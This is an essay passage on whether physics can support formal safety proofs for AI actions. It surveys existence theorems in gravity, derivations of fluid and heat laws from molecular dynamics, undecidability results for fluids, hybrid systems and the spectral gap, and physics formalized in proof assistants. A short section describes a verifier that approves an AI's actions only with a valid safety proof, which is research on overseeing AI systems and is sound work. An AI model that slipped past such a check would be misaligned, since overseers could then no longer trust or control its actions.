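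Lattice calculations at different spacings can be used to estimate a particle's mass at zero spacing. Suppose that a simulation gives a mass of 980 units at a spacing of 0.1 femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres) and 950 at half that spacing. If the error is proportional to the square of the spacing, halving the spacing divides the error by four. Since the two results differ by 30, the errors are 40 and 10, and the mass is 940. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues used a more careful version of this method to calculate the masses of the proton and other particles. Their value for the proton agreed with experiment, with an uncertainty of about 4 percent.

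Neither step is a proof. The extrapolation assumes that the error follows the expected pattern. On a lattice with 64 points in each direction of space and 128 in time, a prediction is an integral over roughly a billion variables, because the lattice has about 134 million links with eight numbers for each. Computers estimate this integral by random sampling, which gives a statistical error bar instead of proven bounds.

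A verifier could still define its world model on a finite lattice, where existence is not in doubt, and treat the difference from nature as model error, but it would seldom need to. As with catalysts, the designers of a nuclear reactor can measure the rates they need, and a proof of the mass gap would not change their safety analysis.

### Existence theorems for general relativity

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Einstein's equations relate this curvature to the energy and momentum of matter:

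R_μν − ½R·g_μν = (8πG/c⁴)·T_μν.

The unknown is the metric g_μν, which determines distances and times. R_μν and R are measures of curvature calculated from it, and T_μν describes the matter.

The equations cannot determine the metric completely, because relabelling the points of spacetime turns one solution into a different-looking one that describes the same physics. Yvonne Choquet-Bruhat solved this problem in 1952 by requiring each coordinate to satisfy a wave equation. In such coordinates, Einstein's equations for empty space become wave equations for the metric, whose waves travel at the speed of light. She proved that these equations are well-posed for a short time. The initial curvature of space and its rate of change must satisfy four constraint equations, much as the initial electric field in Maxwell's theory must be consistent with the charges. In 1969 she and Robert Geroch proved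 that each set of initial data satisfying these constraints determines a unique largest spacetime.

A spacetime that solves Einstein's equations may be incomplete. Roger Penrose proved in 1965 that if gravity in an infinite space becomes strong enough to make even outward-directed light converge, and energy is never negative, then the path of some light ray ends after a finite length. The theorem does not show what happens at the end. For weak gravity, Demetrios Christodoulou and Sergiu Klainerman proved in 1993 that a small enough disturbance of empty, flat spacetime spreads out and fades, and that the solution lasts forever. Their result is the counterpart of the theorem that slow, small flows of a viscous fluid stay smooth.

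### Black holes and cosmic censorship

A black hole solution is useful to physics only if it is stable under small disturbances, since every real black hole is subject to them. In 2021 Mihalis Dafermos, Gustav Holzegel, Igor Rodnianski and Martin Taylor proved this stability for a black hole that does not rotate. Most disturbances give a black hole some rotation, so their proof covers only starting data that lead to a final state without any. In 2022 Klainerman, Jérémie Szeftel and Elena Giorgi completed a proof for slowly rotating black holes, in a series of papers totaling more than a thousand pages. They showed that such a black hole, when slightly disturbed, settles into another with a slightly different mass and rotation. The theorem does not cover fast-rotating black holes such as the one whose formation physicists detected in 2015, which rotates at about two thirds of the maximum rate.

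Cosmic censorship is Penrose's name for two conjectures about gravitational collapse. The weak version is that singularities, where the curvature becomes infinite, normally form inside black holes, so nobody far away can see them. The qualifier "normally" is needed because Christodoulou found a visible singularity in the collapse of a spherical cloud of a simple kind of matter. He then proved in 1999 that almost any small change to the starting data hides it inside a black hole.

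The strong version of cosmic censorship holds that the spacetime determined by typical starting data cannot continue into a region that the data do not determine. In 2017 Dafermos and Jonathan Luk proved that one form of this is false, assuming that rotating black holes are stable from the outside. Inside such a black hole, the metric can continue without a jump beyond the determined region in more than one way. A less demanding form could still be true, because the metric's derivatives probably become too large at the boundary for Einstein's equations to make sense across it. As of 2025, nobody had proved either version of cosmic censorship for empty space in general.

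These questions do not affect a satellite. Its clock runs fast compared with one on the ground because gravity is weaker in orbit, and slow because the satellite is moving. For GPS the two effects are about 46 and 7 microseconds a day, a net gain of about 38 after rounding. Without a correction, the error in distance would grow by over 11 kilometres a day. A first approximation to Einstein's equations gives both clock effects. The terms it neglects are about a billion times smaller and would change the distance by at most a few hundredths of a millimetre a day. A proof about navigation could use the approximate formula with an allowance for those terms.

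### Quantum gravity

No established theory describes gravity and quantum fields together at all energies. The methods that work for Yang-Mills theory fail for gravity because gravity grows stronger at high energies, while the Yang-Mills force weakens. The strength of gravity between particles of energy E is about (E/E_P)², where E_P, the Planck energy, is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ gigaelectronvolts. Removing the cutoff order by order would introduce infinitely many new constants, which experiments could never all measure. String theory and loop quantum gravity are attempts at a complete theory, but no experiment has confirmed either.

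With a cutoff, quantum gravity gives perfectly usable predictions at low energies. John Donoghue showed in the 1990s how to calculate the leading quantum correction to Newton's law of gravity. In its later, corrected form, it changes the attraction energy of two masses at a distance r by the fraction

(41/10π)·(ℓ_P/r)²,

where ℓ_P, the Planck length, is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At a distance of one millimetre this is about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴, far too small for any instrument to detect. The missing theory matters at the centre of a black hole, in the last moments of an evaporating one, and at the beginning of the universe. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches an energy about 10¹⁵ times below E_P.

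The gap has nevertheless come up in one real safety review, that of the Large Hadron Collider. In some speculative theories, extra dimensions of space lower the true Planck energy so far that the collider could produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate at once, but that prediction depends on combining gravity with quantum theory. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore asked what would happen if they did not evaporate. The Earth's survival under billions of years of higher-energy cosmic rays does not settle the question, because any black holes the rays made would be moving so fast that they could pass straight through, while a collider could make slow ones that the Earth would capture. Giddings and Mangano looked instead at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were dangerous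 to the Earth, they would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

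## Derivations of everyday physics from underlying laws

A proof about a pump, a bridge or an oven uses engineering equations for fluids, solids and heat, and must assume any equation that no one has derived from the laws that govern molecules. A derivation would also show when the equation holds and how far off it can be. Mathematicians have such a derivation for very thin gases, but not for water, steel or the heat passing through a brick.

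### Hilbert's sixth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert presented a list of problems. The sixth asked for axioms for the parts of physics that already relied on mathematics, above all probability and mechanics. Hilbert named two specific tasks. One was to give axioms for probability, which Andrey Kolmogorov did in 1933. The other was to work out the limits that lead "from the atomistic view to the laws of motion of continua", as quoted in *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025). Hilbert suggested going through Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases, which describes a gas at a level between single molecules and a continuous fluid.

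### Hard spheres and the Boltzmann equation

The simplest model of a gas consists of N identical balls of diameter ε in a box of side 1. The balls move in straight lines until two touch, and then those two swap the components of their velocities along the line between their centres. Every starting state, except for a set of zero volume, leads to exactly one motion, in which no two collisions happen at the same instant.

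Boltzmann replaced the individual balls with a density n(t, x, v), the share of them near the point x with velocity close to v. In three dimensions it obeys

∂n/∂t + v·∇n = α ∫∫ [(v − v₁)·ω]₊ (n′n₁′ − n n₁) dω dv₁, with α = Nε².

The left side describes free flight. On the right, n n₁ counts collisions that knock a ball out of velocity v, and n′n₁′ counts those that knock one into it. The direction ω runs between the centres of the colliding balls, and the bracket accounts for fast head-on approaches being more frequent than slow or glancing ones.

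The products assume that two balls about to collide are statistically independent. Balls that have already collided with each other are not, so the equation can be right only if such balls rarely collide again. Harold Grad identified the limit in which this should happen, where the number of balls grows and their diameter shrinks while α stays fixed. This also keeps the average distance between collisions fixed. Halving the diameter therefore takes four times as many balls, but together they fill half as much volume as before, so the volume they fill tends to zero in the limit.

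The Boltzmann equation also has a direction in time that Newton's laws lack, because its entropy never decreases. A derivation can produce this direction because it starts from random, nearly independent positions and velocities. Reversing every velocity later would send the gas back to its starting positions, but the reversed state contains correlations that the theorem's assumptions exclude. The theorem is therefore probabilistic and does not rule out rare starting states from which all the gas rushes into one corner.

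### From Lanford's theorem to long times

Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that the hard-sphere gas follows the Boltzmann equation for a short time. *From Newton to Boltzmann* (2012), which completes the proof and extends it to other short-range forces, puts that time at a fraction of the average wait for a first collision, which is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds in room air. The proof stops working before most particles have collided (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

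Lanford's method writes the density as a sum over possible collision histories. The number of histories with k collisions grows roughly like k!, while requiring the collisions to happen in order contributes a factor of tᵏ/k!. The terms are then about (Ct)ᵏ for some constant C, so their sum is certain to converge only if t is below 1/C.

The argument cannot simply be repeated over successive short intervals, because the balls are no longer independent when the second interval begins. Yu Deng and Zaher Hani had met the same obstacle in a problem about interacting waves, where they had to carry the correlations from each interval into the next, as HLF Foundation's *How a Fried-Chicken Question Helped a Mathematician Cut Through Time* explains. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2024) did this for balls. They track the part of the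 joint distribution that independence does not explain, and represent each collision history as a diagram. An algorithm then cuts the diagram into small pieces that they can estimate separately. A repeat meeting is improbable because it requires a ball to be aimed very precisely, and the algorithm finds enough of these small factors to outweigh the number of diagrams.

Their theorem holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution. This condition is restrictive. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (2026) notes that mathematicians have proved the existence of long-time solutions only in specific settings. In one such setting, a gas close to equilibrium, solutions last forever.

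### From the Boltzmann equation to a fluid

In the next step, α grows, so molecules collide more and more often. Frequent collisions force the velocities near each point into a bell curve, described by a density ρ, an average velocity u and a temperature T. The fluid equations describe how these three quantities change. Other mathematicians had already proved several versions of this step. Deng and colleagues extended the long-time theorem to a box with opposite faces joined, where a few balls can collide any number of times, and combined the two steps.

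They derived the incompressible Navier-Stokes equations, together with an equation for heat, for a gas close to equilibrium with flow speeds about 1/α of the molecular speed. For a gas with larger variations, they derived the compressible Euler equations. Both results assume that the fluid equations have a smooth solution over the period in question, but the blow-up theorems show that this is not guaranteed. The box also has no walls, so the derivation doesn't cover the thin layer of slow air that causes much of the drag on a wing.

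The order of the limits matters as well. One can first let the balls shrink with α fixed and only afterwards let α grow. If both change together, α has to grow extremely slowly. The precise condition is

max(1, α) · max(1, A) · max(1, t) ≪ √(log|log ε|),

where t is the duration, A bounds the size of the Boltzmann solution, and ≪ means smaller by some unspecified factor.

### Real air and water

A cubic metre of room air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules with an effective diameter of about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. This makes α about 3.4 million, while the right side of the condition is about 1.75, so air fails the condition by a factor of about two million, however short the time. To satisfy it with this α, the ratio of the box's width to the molecule's diameter would have to be so large that writing down the number of digits in it would take about five trillion digits. Deng and colleagues think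 it would be difficult to improve the condition much with their methods.

In other respects air resembles the model fairly well. Its molecules fill about 0.07 percent of the space and travel about 180 diameters between collisions. Water molecules fill nearly 40 percent of the space and are always interacting with several neighbours, so they lack the free flight between collisions that the Boltzmann equation describes. The limit also gives the ideal gas pressure law, which would predict a pressure of about 1,300 atmospheres for water at its normal density and room temperature.

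*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) makes a similar objection. It calls the result "a rescaled gas—not a true fluid" and argues that Hilbert's problem stays open until there is a theory for all densities and a derivation that does not pass through kinetic theory. The second demand seems too strong, because Hilbert proposed Boltzmann's route through kinetic theory, and the 2024 paper limits its claim to a rarefied gas of hard spheres. The point about density is correct and matters more to engineers, because a theorem about rarefied gases does not support a proof about a water pump.

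Two results from autumn 2026 make the molecules more realistic. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials* (Deng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) replaces the hard balls with particles that repel each other smoothly at short range. Three or more of these particles can interact at once, and a few of them can collide very many times in a short period, so the proof treats each such cluster of interactions as a single event and tracks only how particles enter and leave it. OpenAI's models proved a three-dimensional version that also allows molecules to attract each other, as real molecules do, but this version gives no rate of convergence. Both results still use Grad's limit of vanishing density.

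OpenAI's proof was part of its large release of 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result in that release took about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro's computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the release, 42 percent of them with a complete Lean proof. A verifier needs the Lean proof, and the theorem must apply to the verifier's particular object.

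### Limit theorems and explicit bounds

A limit theorem describes what happens as some quantity goes to infinity or zero, so it may have no consequences for any object that exists. For example, a sequence that equals 1 for its first 10¹⁰⁰ terms and 0 afterwards converges to 0, but nobody will ever build anything with 10¹⁰⁰ parts.

An explicit bound applies to a finite object and contains only known numbers. Suppose N molecules are placed in a box independently and at random. The law of large numbers, a limit theorem, implies that the share in the left half approaches one half as N grows. Chebyshev's inequality gives an explicit bound on the probability that this share differs from one half by more than a, which is at most 1/(4Na²). For a cubic metre of air and a = 10⁻⁶, the probability is at most 10⁻¹⁴. A safety proof can use that number if it also justifies the assumption of independence.

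The long-time theorem limits the total difference between the true density and Boltzmann's to ε^θ, where θ is a positive number that depends on the dimension. The theorem does not give the value of θ, so the bound is not explicit. With ε = 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, it would be 0.00002 if θ were 0.5 and 0.8 if θ were 0.01. The total difference between two probability densities is at most 2, so a bound of 0.8 would be almost worthless. The theorem also requires ε to be "small enough" without giving a threshold.

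A verifier would need a much more specific theorem. It might guarantee that, for air moving below 50 metres per second in a duct of a given shape, the average velocity in every cubic millimetre stays within a millimetre per second of the Navier-Stokes solution for ten seconds, with a failure probability below 10⁻¹². No present result comes close to this, so the fluid equations remain an assumption in a safety proof, with an error margin taken from experiments. The limit theorem is still evidence that the equations have the right form for a thin gas. It also shows where they are likely to be inaccurate, such as in channels not much wider than the 66 nanometres that an air molecule travels on average between collisions.

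### Fourier's law

Joseph Fourier's law of 1822 makes the flow of heat proportional to the temperature gradient:

J = −κ∇T,

where κ is the conductivity of the material. Combined with conservation of energy, it gives the standard heat equation. Experiments confirm it for a great many materials, but *A review on the kinetic theory of oscillator chains* (2026) still called its derivation from the motion of atoms one of the major open challenges of mathematical physics in June.

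The usual test case is a chain of n atoms joined by springs, with one end kept hot and the other cold. Dividing the heat current by the temperature gradient gives a conductivity κₙ, and Fourier's law holds if κₙ approaches a finite limit as the chain grows. With perfect springs, κₙ grows in proportion to n, because vibrations pass along the chain without scattering and a chain twice as long carries the same heat current under half the gradient. *Mathematical analysis and numerical methods for the computation of transport coefficients* (2026) reports that κₙ converges in simulations of common three-dimensional solids, while the law's validity in one dimension remains unsettled. Deriving the law requires proving that the atoms scatter each other's vibrations thoroughly enough over very long times.

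Many theorems get around this by adding random noise to the motion, as *The hydrodynamic limit for the energy transport* (September 2026) still does. *Heat equation from a deterministic dynamics* (Canestrari, Liverani and Olla, 2023) removes the randomness. Its atoms obey Newton's equations with an added external force that is chaotic but deterministic. Like a magnetic field, this force changes a particle's direction but not its energy. *Synchronization and averaging in partially hyperbolic systems with fast and slow variables* (2024) outlines the general strategy, which is to derive an equation for the slow exchange of energy between neighbouring atoms and then take the limit of many atoms. The time scale grows as the square of the number of atoms, because heat takes four times as long to spread twice as far. This limit gives the heat equation. In a real crystal, though, there is no such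 external force, so the chaos has to come from the interactions between the atoms.

Even a full derivation of Fourier's law would establish only the form of the law. The thermal conductivity κ depends on impurities, and is about 80 watts per metre per kelvin for pure iron but about 15 for stainless steel. A proof that the outside of an oven stays cool needs an upper limit on the conductivity of its walls, which has to come from measurement.

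### Crystals and melting

Nearly every substance forms a crystal when it is cold enough. The mathematical question is whether the lowest-energy arrangement of N atoms is close to a repeating pattern when N is large. The stability of matter does not settle this question. In the working paper *Why does matter crystallise?* (26 November 2026), Duda reports that mathematicians have proved crystallisation only for special forces and that the three-dimensional problem with realistic forces is open.

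For coins on a table the answer is known exactly. If each contact between two coins lowers the energy by one unit, the lowest energy belongs to the arrangement with the most contacts. Heiko Harborth proved in 1974 that N equal coins can have at most

3N − √(12N − 3)

contacts, rounded down. For seven coins this is 21 − 9 = 12, which one coin surrounded by six others achieves. Heitmann and Radin proved in 1980 that the best arrangements are always pieces of the triangular lattice. These are explicit theorems, true for seven coins as well as for a billion.

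In three dimensions, counting contacts is not enough to determine which crystal structure atoms form, because equal spheres can form layers that stack in infinitely many ways, all with the same density and with twelve contacts per sphere in the interior. The structure then depends on weaker forces between more distant atoms. In the standard simple model of argon, the two most regular stackings differ in energy by about 0.01 percent, and the one with lower energy is not the one that real argon adopts. A proof for real argon would need forces accurate enough to get this difference right.

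Melting is harder, because it involves every arrangement of particles that heat makes likely. Sharp transitions also exist only in the limit of infinitely many particles. The properties of a finite system on a grid come from a finite sum of terms that vary smoothly with temperature, so they cannot jump at an exact temperature. A safety proof therefore needs a different kind of statement, such as an upper bound on the probability that a part loses its order at a given temperature.

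Rudolf Peierls found such a bound in 1936 for a simple magnet. Each point of a square grid carries an arrow that points up or down, and every pair of neighbours that disagree adds an energy of 2J. Suppose all the arrows along the edge of the grid point up. Any downward arrow must then lie within a closed loop that separates disagreeing neighbours. A loop of length ℓ adds 2Jℓ, so its probability is at most e^(−2Jℓ/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At most (ℓ/2)·3^(ℓ−1) loops of that length surround a given point. When kT = J, summing the product of these two bounds over all even lengths from four upwards shows that the chance of any particular arrow pointing down is below 2.4 percent, whatever the size of the grid.

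As of 2025, nobody had proved a comparable theorem for atoms that move freely in three dimensions under realistic forces. Such a theorem is probably still missing, because a proof of melting must show that the solid is ordered below its melting point, and Duda's paper describes that order as unproved even for the lowest-energy state.

### The strength of materials

The strength of a metal depends mainly on defects in its crystal structure. Yakov Frenkel estimated in 1926 that one plane of atoms in a perfect crystal should slide over the next at a stress of about G/2π, where G is the crystal's stiffness against shear. For copper this is about 7.6 gigapascals, but real single crystals of copper start to deform permanently at about one megapascal, thousands of times less. Real crystals contain dislocations, lines where the pattern of atoms is out of step, which let the planes slip a little at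 a time. The number of dislocations depends on how the metal was cast, rolled and heated, and that history can't be derived from the forces between atoms.

Theorems about states of lowest energy also cannot prove that a loaded structure will hold. Breaking a stretched rod takes energy to create two new surfaces, but it releases the energy stored in the stretching. For steel under a stress of 200 megapascals, breaking lowers the total energy of any rod longer than about 40 micrometres. Every loaded steel cable on a bridge would therefore have less energy in pieces. The cable holds because breaking would take an extremely long time to start, so a proof would have to put a lower bound on that time.

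Engineers handle this with a measured quantity. Alan Griffith showed in 1920 that a crack of half-length a in a brittle sheet starts to grow at a stress of about

√(2Eγ/πa),

where E is the material's stiffness and γ the energy needed to create each square metre of new surface. For ordinary glass with a crack of half-length 0.1 millimetres, this is about 20 megapascals. A verifier can take Griffith's formula as an assumption and prove that a window survives every permitted load, as long as an inspection has ruled out longer cracks.

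## Theorems on what cannot be decided or computed

For several physical models, mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer a certain yes-or-no question correctly in every case, even given the exact equations. Most of the proofs show that the model can simulate a computer, so a limit on what computers can decide, which Alan Turing proved in 1936, also applies to the model. People sometimes cite these theorems as evidence that nobody can prove physical systems safe.

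### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every program. Suppose some program H did. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program P, uses H to find out whether P halts when it reads its own text, and does the opposite. If D reads its own text, it halts exactly when it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

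The same limit applies to proofs. If a program halts, running it proves that it does. Suppose a consistent set of axioms could also prove that a program runs forever whenever it does. A computer could then solve the halting problem by running any given program while searching through all possible proofs, because one or the other would eventually give the answer. No computer can do that, so some programs run forever although the axioms cannot prove it. Safety statements often have this harder form, because they assert that something never happens.

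### A fluid flow that runs a program

*Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) constructs a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in which a small parcel of fluid enters a certain region if and only if a chosen program halts. The construction starts from a Turing machine, which has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. At each step, the machine rewrites the symbol under the head, moves the head at most one cell, and updates its internal state. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

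The construction turns the tape into a point in a square. Write the internal state onto the tape beside the head and recode everything as 0s and 1s. Let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be the symbols from the head rightwards, and s₋₁, s₋₂ and so on those to its left. The coordinates of the point are

x = 2s₋₁/3 + 2s₋₂/9 + 2s₋₃/27 + …,  y = 2s₀/3 + 2s₁/9 + 2s₂/27 + …

For example, if the tape reads 1, 0, 1 from the head rightwards and is 0 everywhere else, the point is x = 0, y = 20/27. Rewriting a symbol near the head moves the point by a fixed amount. Moving one cell to the right replaces y with 3y − 2s₀ and x with (x + 2s₀)/3, which here gives x = 2/3, y = 2/9. Each rule therefore slides a small block of the square and may stretch it in one direction while squeezing it by the same factor in the other.

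These moves preserve area. Cardona and colleagues choose a universal machine whose steps are reversible, so no two blocks land in the same place, and the gaps between blocks leave room to join the moves into one smooth map of a disk. The disk then becomes a cross-section of a doughnut-shaped region in which the fluid circulates. A parcel of fluid that leaves the disk returns, after one trip around the doughnut, at the point where the map sends it, so each trip carries out one step of the program. A theorem of John Etnyre and Robert Ghrist guarantees that this motion solves the Euler equations if one measures distances suitably.

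The leading digits of the coordinates encode the internal state, so every halted configuration lies in one of a few known blocks. Let U be a region around those blocks. A parcel released at the point that encodes a program enters U if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that could predict whether the parcel enters U for every starting point would solve the halting problem, so none exists. CNRS's *Undecidable fluid particle paths and 3D fluid computers* compares the parcel to a message in a bottle that may never reach its recipient. Unlike the unpredictability of chaos, this limit remains even if the starting point is known exactly.

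### Viscosity and finite precision in the fluid

This flow exists in a curved space with specially adjusted distances. Cardona and colleagues calculate that viscosity would make its speed decay exponentially, so the parcel would complete only finitely many steps. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using flows on which viscosity has no effect. The theorem still requires a curved space with distances chosen for the purpose, although UPC, Miranda's university, announced that the behaviour could occur in water, air or lava. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a frictionless flow in ordinary space, which tolerates only disturbances that fade quickly at large distances.

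OpenAI's October release contains a more realistic version. As Xie summarizes it, a viscous fluid starts at rest in a periodic box and is driven by a smooth force that stops changing at time 1. The force is chosen so that a marked particle reaches a region if and only if a program halts. The main proof has no Lean version, and the result assumes exact positions.

That assumption fails for real fluids. If the square in Cardona and colleagues' construction is one metre wide, changing the twentieth cell to the left or right of the head moves the parcel by less than a nanometre, a few times the width of a water molecule. The parcel's position can therefore store only about 40 cells. Forty cells have about a trillion possible contents, so a computer can follow the program until it halts or repeats itself, which settles the question. The random motion of molecules would probably destroy the stored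 data long before then.

### Reachability in hybrid systems

Even a few water tanks under computer control can also simulate a program. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can run any program if it can add one to a counter, subtract one, and test whether a counter is zero. A water level of 2⁻ⁿ metres can represent the count n. To raise the count by one, the controller drains the tank at two millimetres per second while filling an empty spare tank at one. When the first tank is empty, the spare holds half the original level and becomes the counter. Swapping the two rates lowers the count by one, and a level of exactly one metre means zero.

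The simulation needs three tanks, one for each of the two counters and one spare. If the controller opens a valve when the program halts, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the valve will ever open. Deciding whether a system can reach a given set of states is called the reachability problem, and it is undecidable for general hybrid systems. Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved that it is decidable for controllers whose only continuous quantities are clocks that run at the same rate, which the controller can reset to zero and compare with fixed whole numbers.

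The tanks also need exact levels, since a count of 33 corresponds to a depth of about one atom. In 2001, Eugene Asarin and Ahmed Bouajjani proved for several kinds of hybrid system that an algorithm will eventually confirm safety if the system stays safe under some positive amount of noise, however small. This is encouraging for safety proofs, because a sensible design has such a margin for noise. But no algorithm can decide in every case whether a margin exists. Other kinds of imprecision help less. Thomas Henzinger and Jean-François Raskin showed in 2000 that reachability can stay undecidable even if the model treats sufficiently similar motions as indistinguishable.

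### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest energy and the next one. It strongly affects how the material behaves near absolute zero. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can take the forces between neighbouring particles on an infinite square lattice and decide whether there is a gap. This holds even when the material is guaranteed to have either a gap of at least 1 or no gap and a continuous range of energies above the lowest.

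For each number n, Cubitt and colleagues design a material that has a gap exactly when a universal machine halts on input n. An angle in the force law encodes the digits of n, and a quantum algorithm writes them onto the machine's tape. The forces make the lowest-energy state a superposition of all the steps of the computation, with a small extra energy if the machine halts. For a single copy of the computation, this extra energy shrinks towards zero as the lattice grows.

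The material therefore runs many copies of the computation. Additional forces arrange the particles in a tiling that never repeats and contains squares whose sizes are powers of 4, with one copy along an edge of each square. If the machine halts, every large enough square adds a little energy, and the total grows without limit as the material gets larger. Cubitt and colleagues then attach a gapless system to the computation and add one separate state with energy zero. Halting raises the gapless system's energies far above zero, which leaves a gap above the separate state. If the machine never halts, those energies start at the lowest energy of the whole system, and there is no gap.

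*Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the objection that such undecidability is meaningless because a computer can calculate the energies of any finite lattice. A computer can do this in principle, but 100 two-state particles already require a matrix with about 10³⁰ rows. The theorem also rules out any general method of extrapolating from small lattices, since a material can look gapless until its squares are large enough for the program to finish.

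The spectral gap problem is also undecidable for a chain of particles, but a tiny change in the forces can make it decidable there. Markers divide the chain into segments, and a segment of length w gains roughly 2^(−2^w) in energy if the program halts within it. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, add an energy penalty proportional to ε for each marker. However small ε is, this penalty exceeds the gain in all but the shortest segments, so a computer only has to check chains up to a fixed length. By their formula, that length is about five particles when ε is one millionth. They expect no comparably simple change to work on the square lattice, where the tiling is much more rigid.

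*The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for infinite materials without boundaries that computes proven upper bounds converging to the true gap. It also proves that no general algorithm can compute lower bounds that converge to the gap. A proof that relies on a minimum gap must therefore use special features of the material.

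### Waves with non-computable values

A function is computable if a program can calculate its value at any point to any requested accuracy. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved in *The wave equation with computable initial data…* (1981) that a solution of the three-dimensional wave equation, ∂²u/∂t² = Δu (in units where the wave speed is 1), can start out computable and later become uncomputable.

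The reason is that waves focus. If the wave starts at rest with a height f(r) that depends only on the distance r from the centre, its height at the centre at time 1 is

u(0, 1) = f(1) + f′(1).

The result depends on the slope of f, and Boche and Pohl (2022) note that a computable function can have a slope that is not computable. To build one, run all programs in parallel and let a(k) be the number of the kth program to halt. Near r = 1, take

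f(r) = Σ 2^(−a(k)) · 2^(−k) · sin(2ᵏ(r − 1)),

and let f fade smoothly to zero elsewhere. The ripples quickly become so low that a few of them determine f to any required accuracy. But each ripple also has a slope of 2^(−a(k)) at r = 1, so f′(1) is the sum of the numbers 2^(−a(k)). The binary digits of this sum record which programs halt, so no program can calculate it.

Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asked whether such a wave could serve as a computer more powerful than a Turing machine. Building one would require arbitrarily fine ripples, and the hundredth already has a wavelength of about 10⁻²⁹ metres if r is in metres. *Goedel and Physics* traces the result to starting data that are not very smooth. A ripple of height 2⁻ᵏ can change the height at the centre by 1, so the equation is not well-posed when starting waves are compared only by height. If a program can also calculate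 the starting slope, the height at the centre is computable. The problem does not arise for quantum particles, because their evolution preserves the distance between wave functions. As Pratt (2008) points out in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*, John Baez proved in 1983 that the motion of any number of charged quantum particles is computable.

### From undecidability to unprovable safety

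An undecidability theorem rules out a method that works for every case, but a particular case may still have a proof. For example, reachability is undecidable for general hybrid systems, yet a few lines of algebra with p + v²/2b prove that the braking cart stops before the wall.

A verifier can approve an action if the AI supplies a valid proof that the action is safe, and refuse it otherwise. Such a verifier does not have to decide every case either. Undecidability means that some safe actions will never be approved, however capable the AI is, which makes the system less useful but no less safe.

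Critics of such plans often bring up the halting problem. Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software or physical machines, because engineers can design both to be provably safe. This is a good answer for anything that engineers control. Programmers can prove that every loop ends by giving it a counter that falls on each pass. The designer of the three tanks can forbid rules that depend on differences smaller than a millimetre.

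The reply is weaker for surroundings that nobody designed, such as a river or a human body, and for machines designed without proofs in mind. Suppose an AI is about to send a file to a computer that runs an unknown program and controls a valve. Predicting whether the valve will open is the same kind of problem as the halting problem. The computer's finite memory makes it decidable in principle, but a single kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, too many to check individually. A verifier can avoid this problem by assuming that the valve may open at any time and requiring a proof that this would be harmless.

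The same approach rarely works for a human body. If the model places no limits on the effects a new drug could have, no proof of safety is possible, and only biological evidence can justify a narrower range. Conservation laws give some limits in any surroundings. A phone battery that stores 50 kilojoules can warm a litre of water by at most about 12 degrees, whatever program controls it. But the same battery could ignite a gas leak that nobody included in the model.

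## Physics already written in proof assistants

A verifier can use a law of physics only after someone has written it in a proof assistant's language. People have done this for parts of many fields, from special relativity to chemical reactors, but physics is still far behind mathematics. In 2026, AI models became able to write very long proofs within days, but people still have to check that the proved statements are the intended ones, which is especially hard in physics.

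### Relativity, chemistry and quantum theory

Special relativity suits a proof assistant because, like Euclid's geometry, it can be derived from a few axioms. *Using Isabelle to verify special relativity, with application to hypercomputation theory* (2012) proves that no observer can move faster than light. Its file on spacetime geometry has about 830 lines, and one key lemma is that distinct parallel lines cannot meet. In *Towards Formalising Schutz' Axioms for Minkowski Spacetime in Isabelle/HOL* (2021), Schmoetten, Palmer and Fleuriot formalized a different set of axioms and had to correct some of the printed arguments. They continued the work in *Formalising Geometric Axioms for Minkowski Spacetime and Without-Loss-of-Generality Theorems* (2022).

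In 2024 Tyler Josephson's group formalized in Lean chemists' standard theories of how gas molecules stick to a surface. One of these, from 1938, assumes the molecules can pile up in layers and uses the sum 1 + x + x² + …, where x is the gas's pressure divided by the pressure at which it condenses. The sum equals 1/(1 − x) only if x is below 1. At twice the condensation pressure, the theory's formula gives a negative amount of gas on a typical surface. Chemists know not to use it there, but Lean's theorem about such sums requires a proof that x is below 1, so the formal statement must include that condition. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) notes that this kind of work makes a theory's assumptions explicit.

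Researchers have since formalized some engineering models. Josephson's group formalized models of constant-temperature chemical reactors, and *Towards a Formalised Framework for Analog Electronics and Circuit Theory* (2026) does similar work for electronic circuits. A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites the reactor work as evidence that many engineering disciplines are moving their models into proof assistants. So far, these formalizations cover only a small part of what engineers use.

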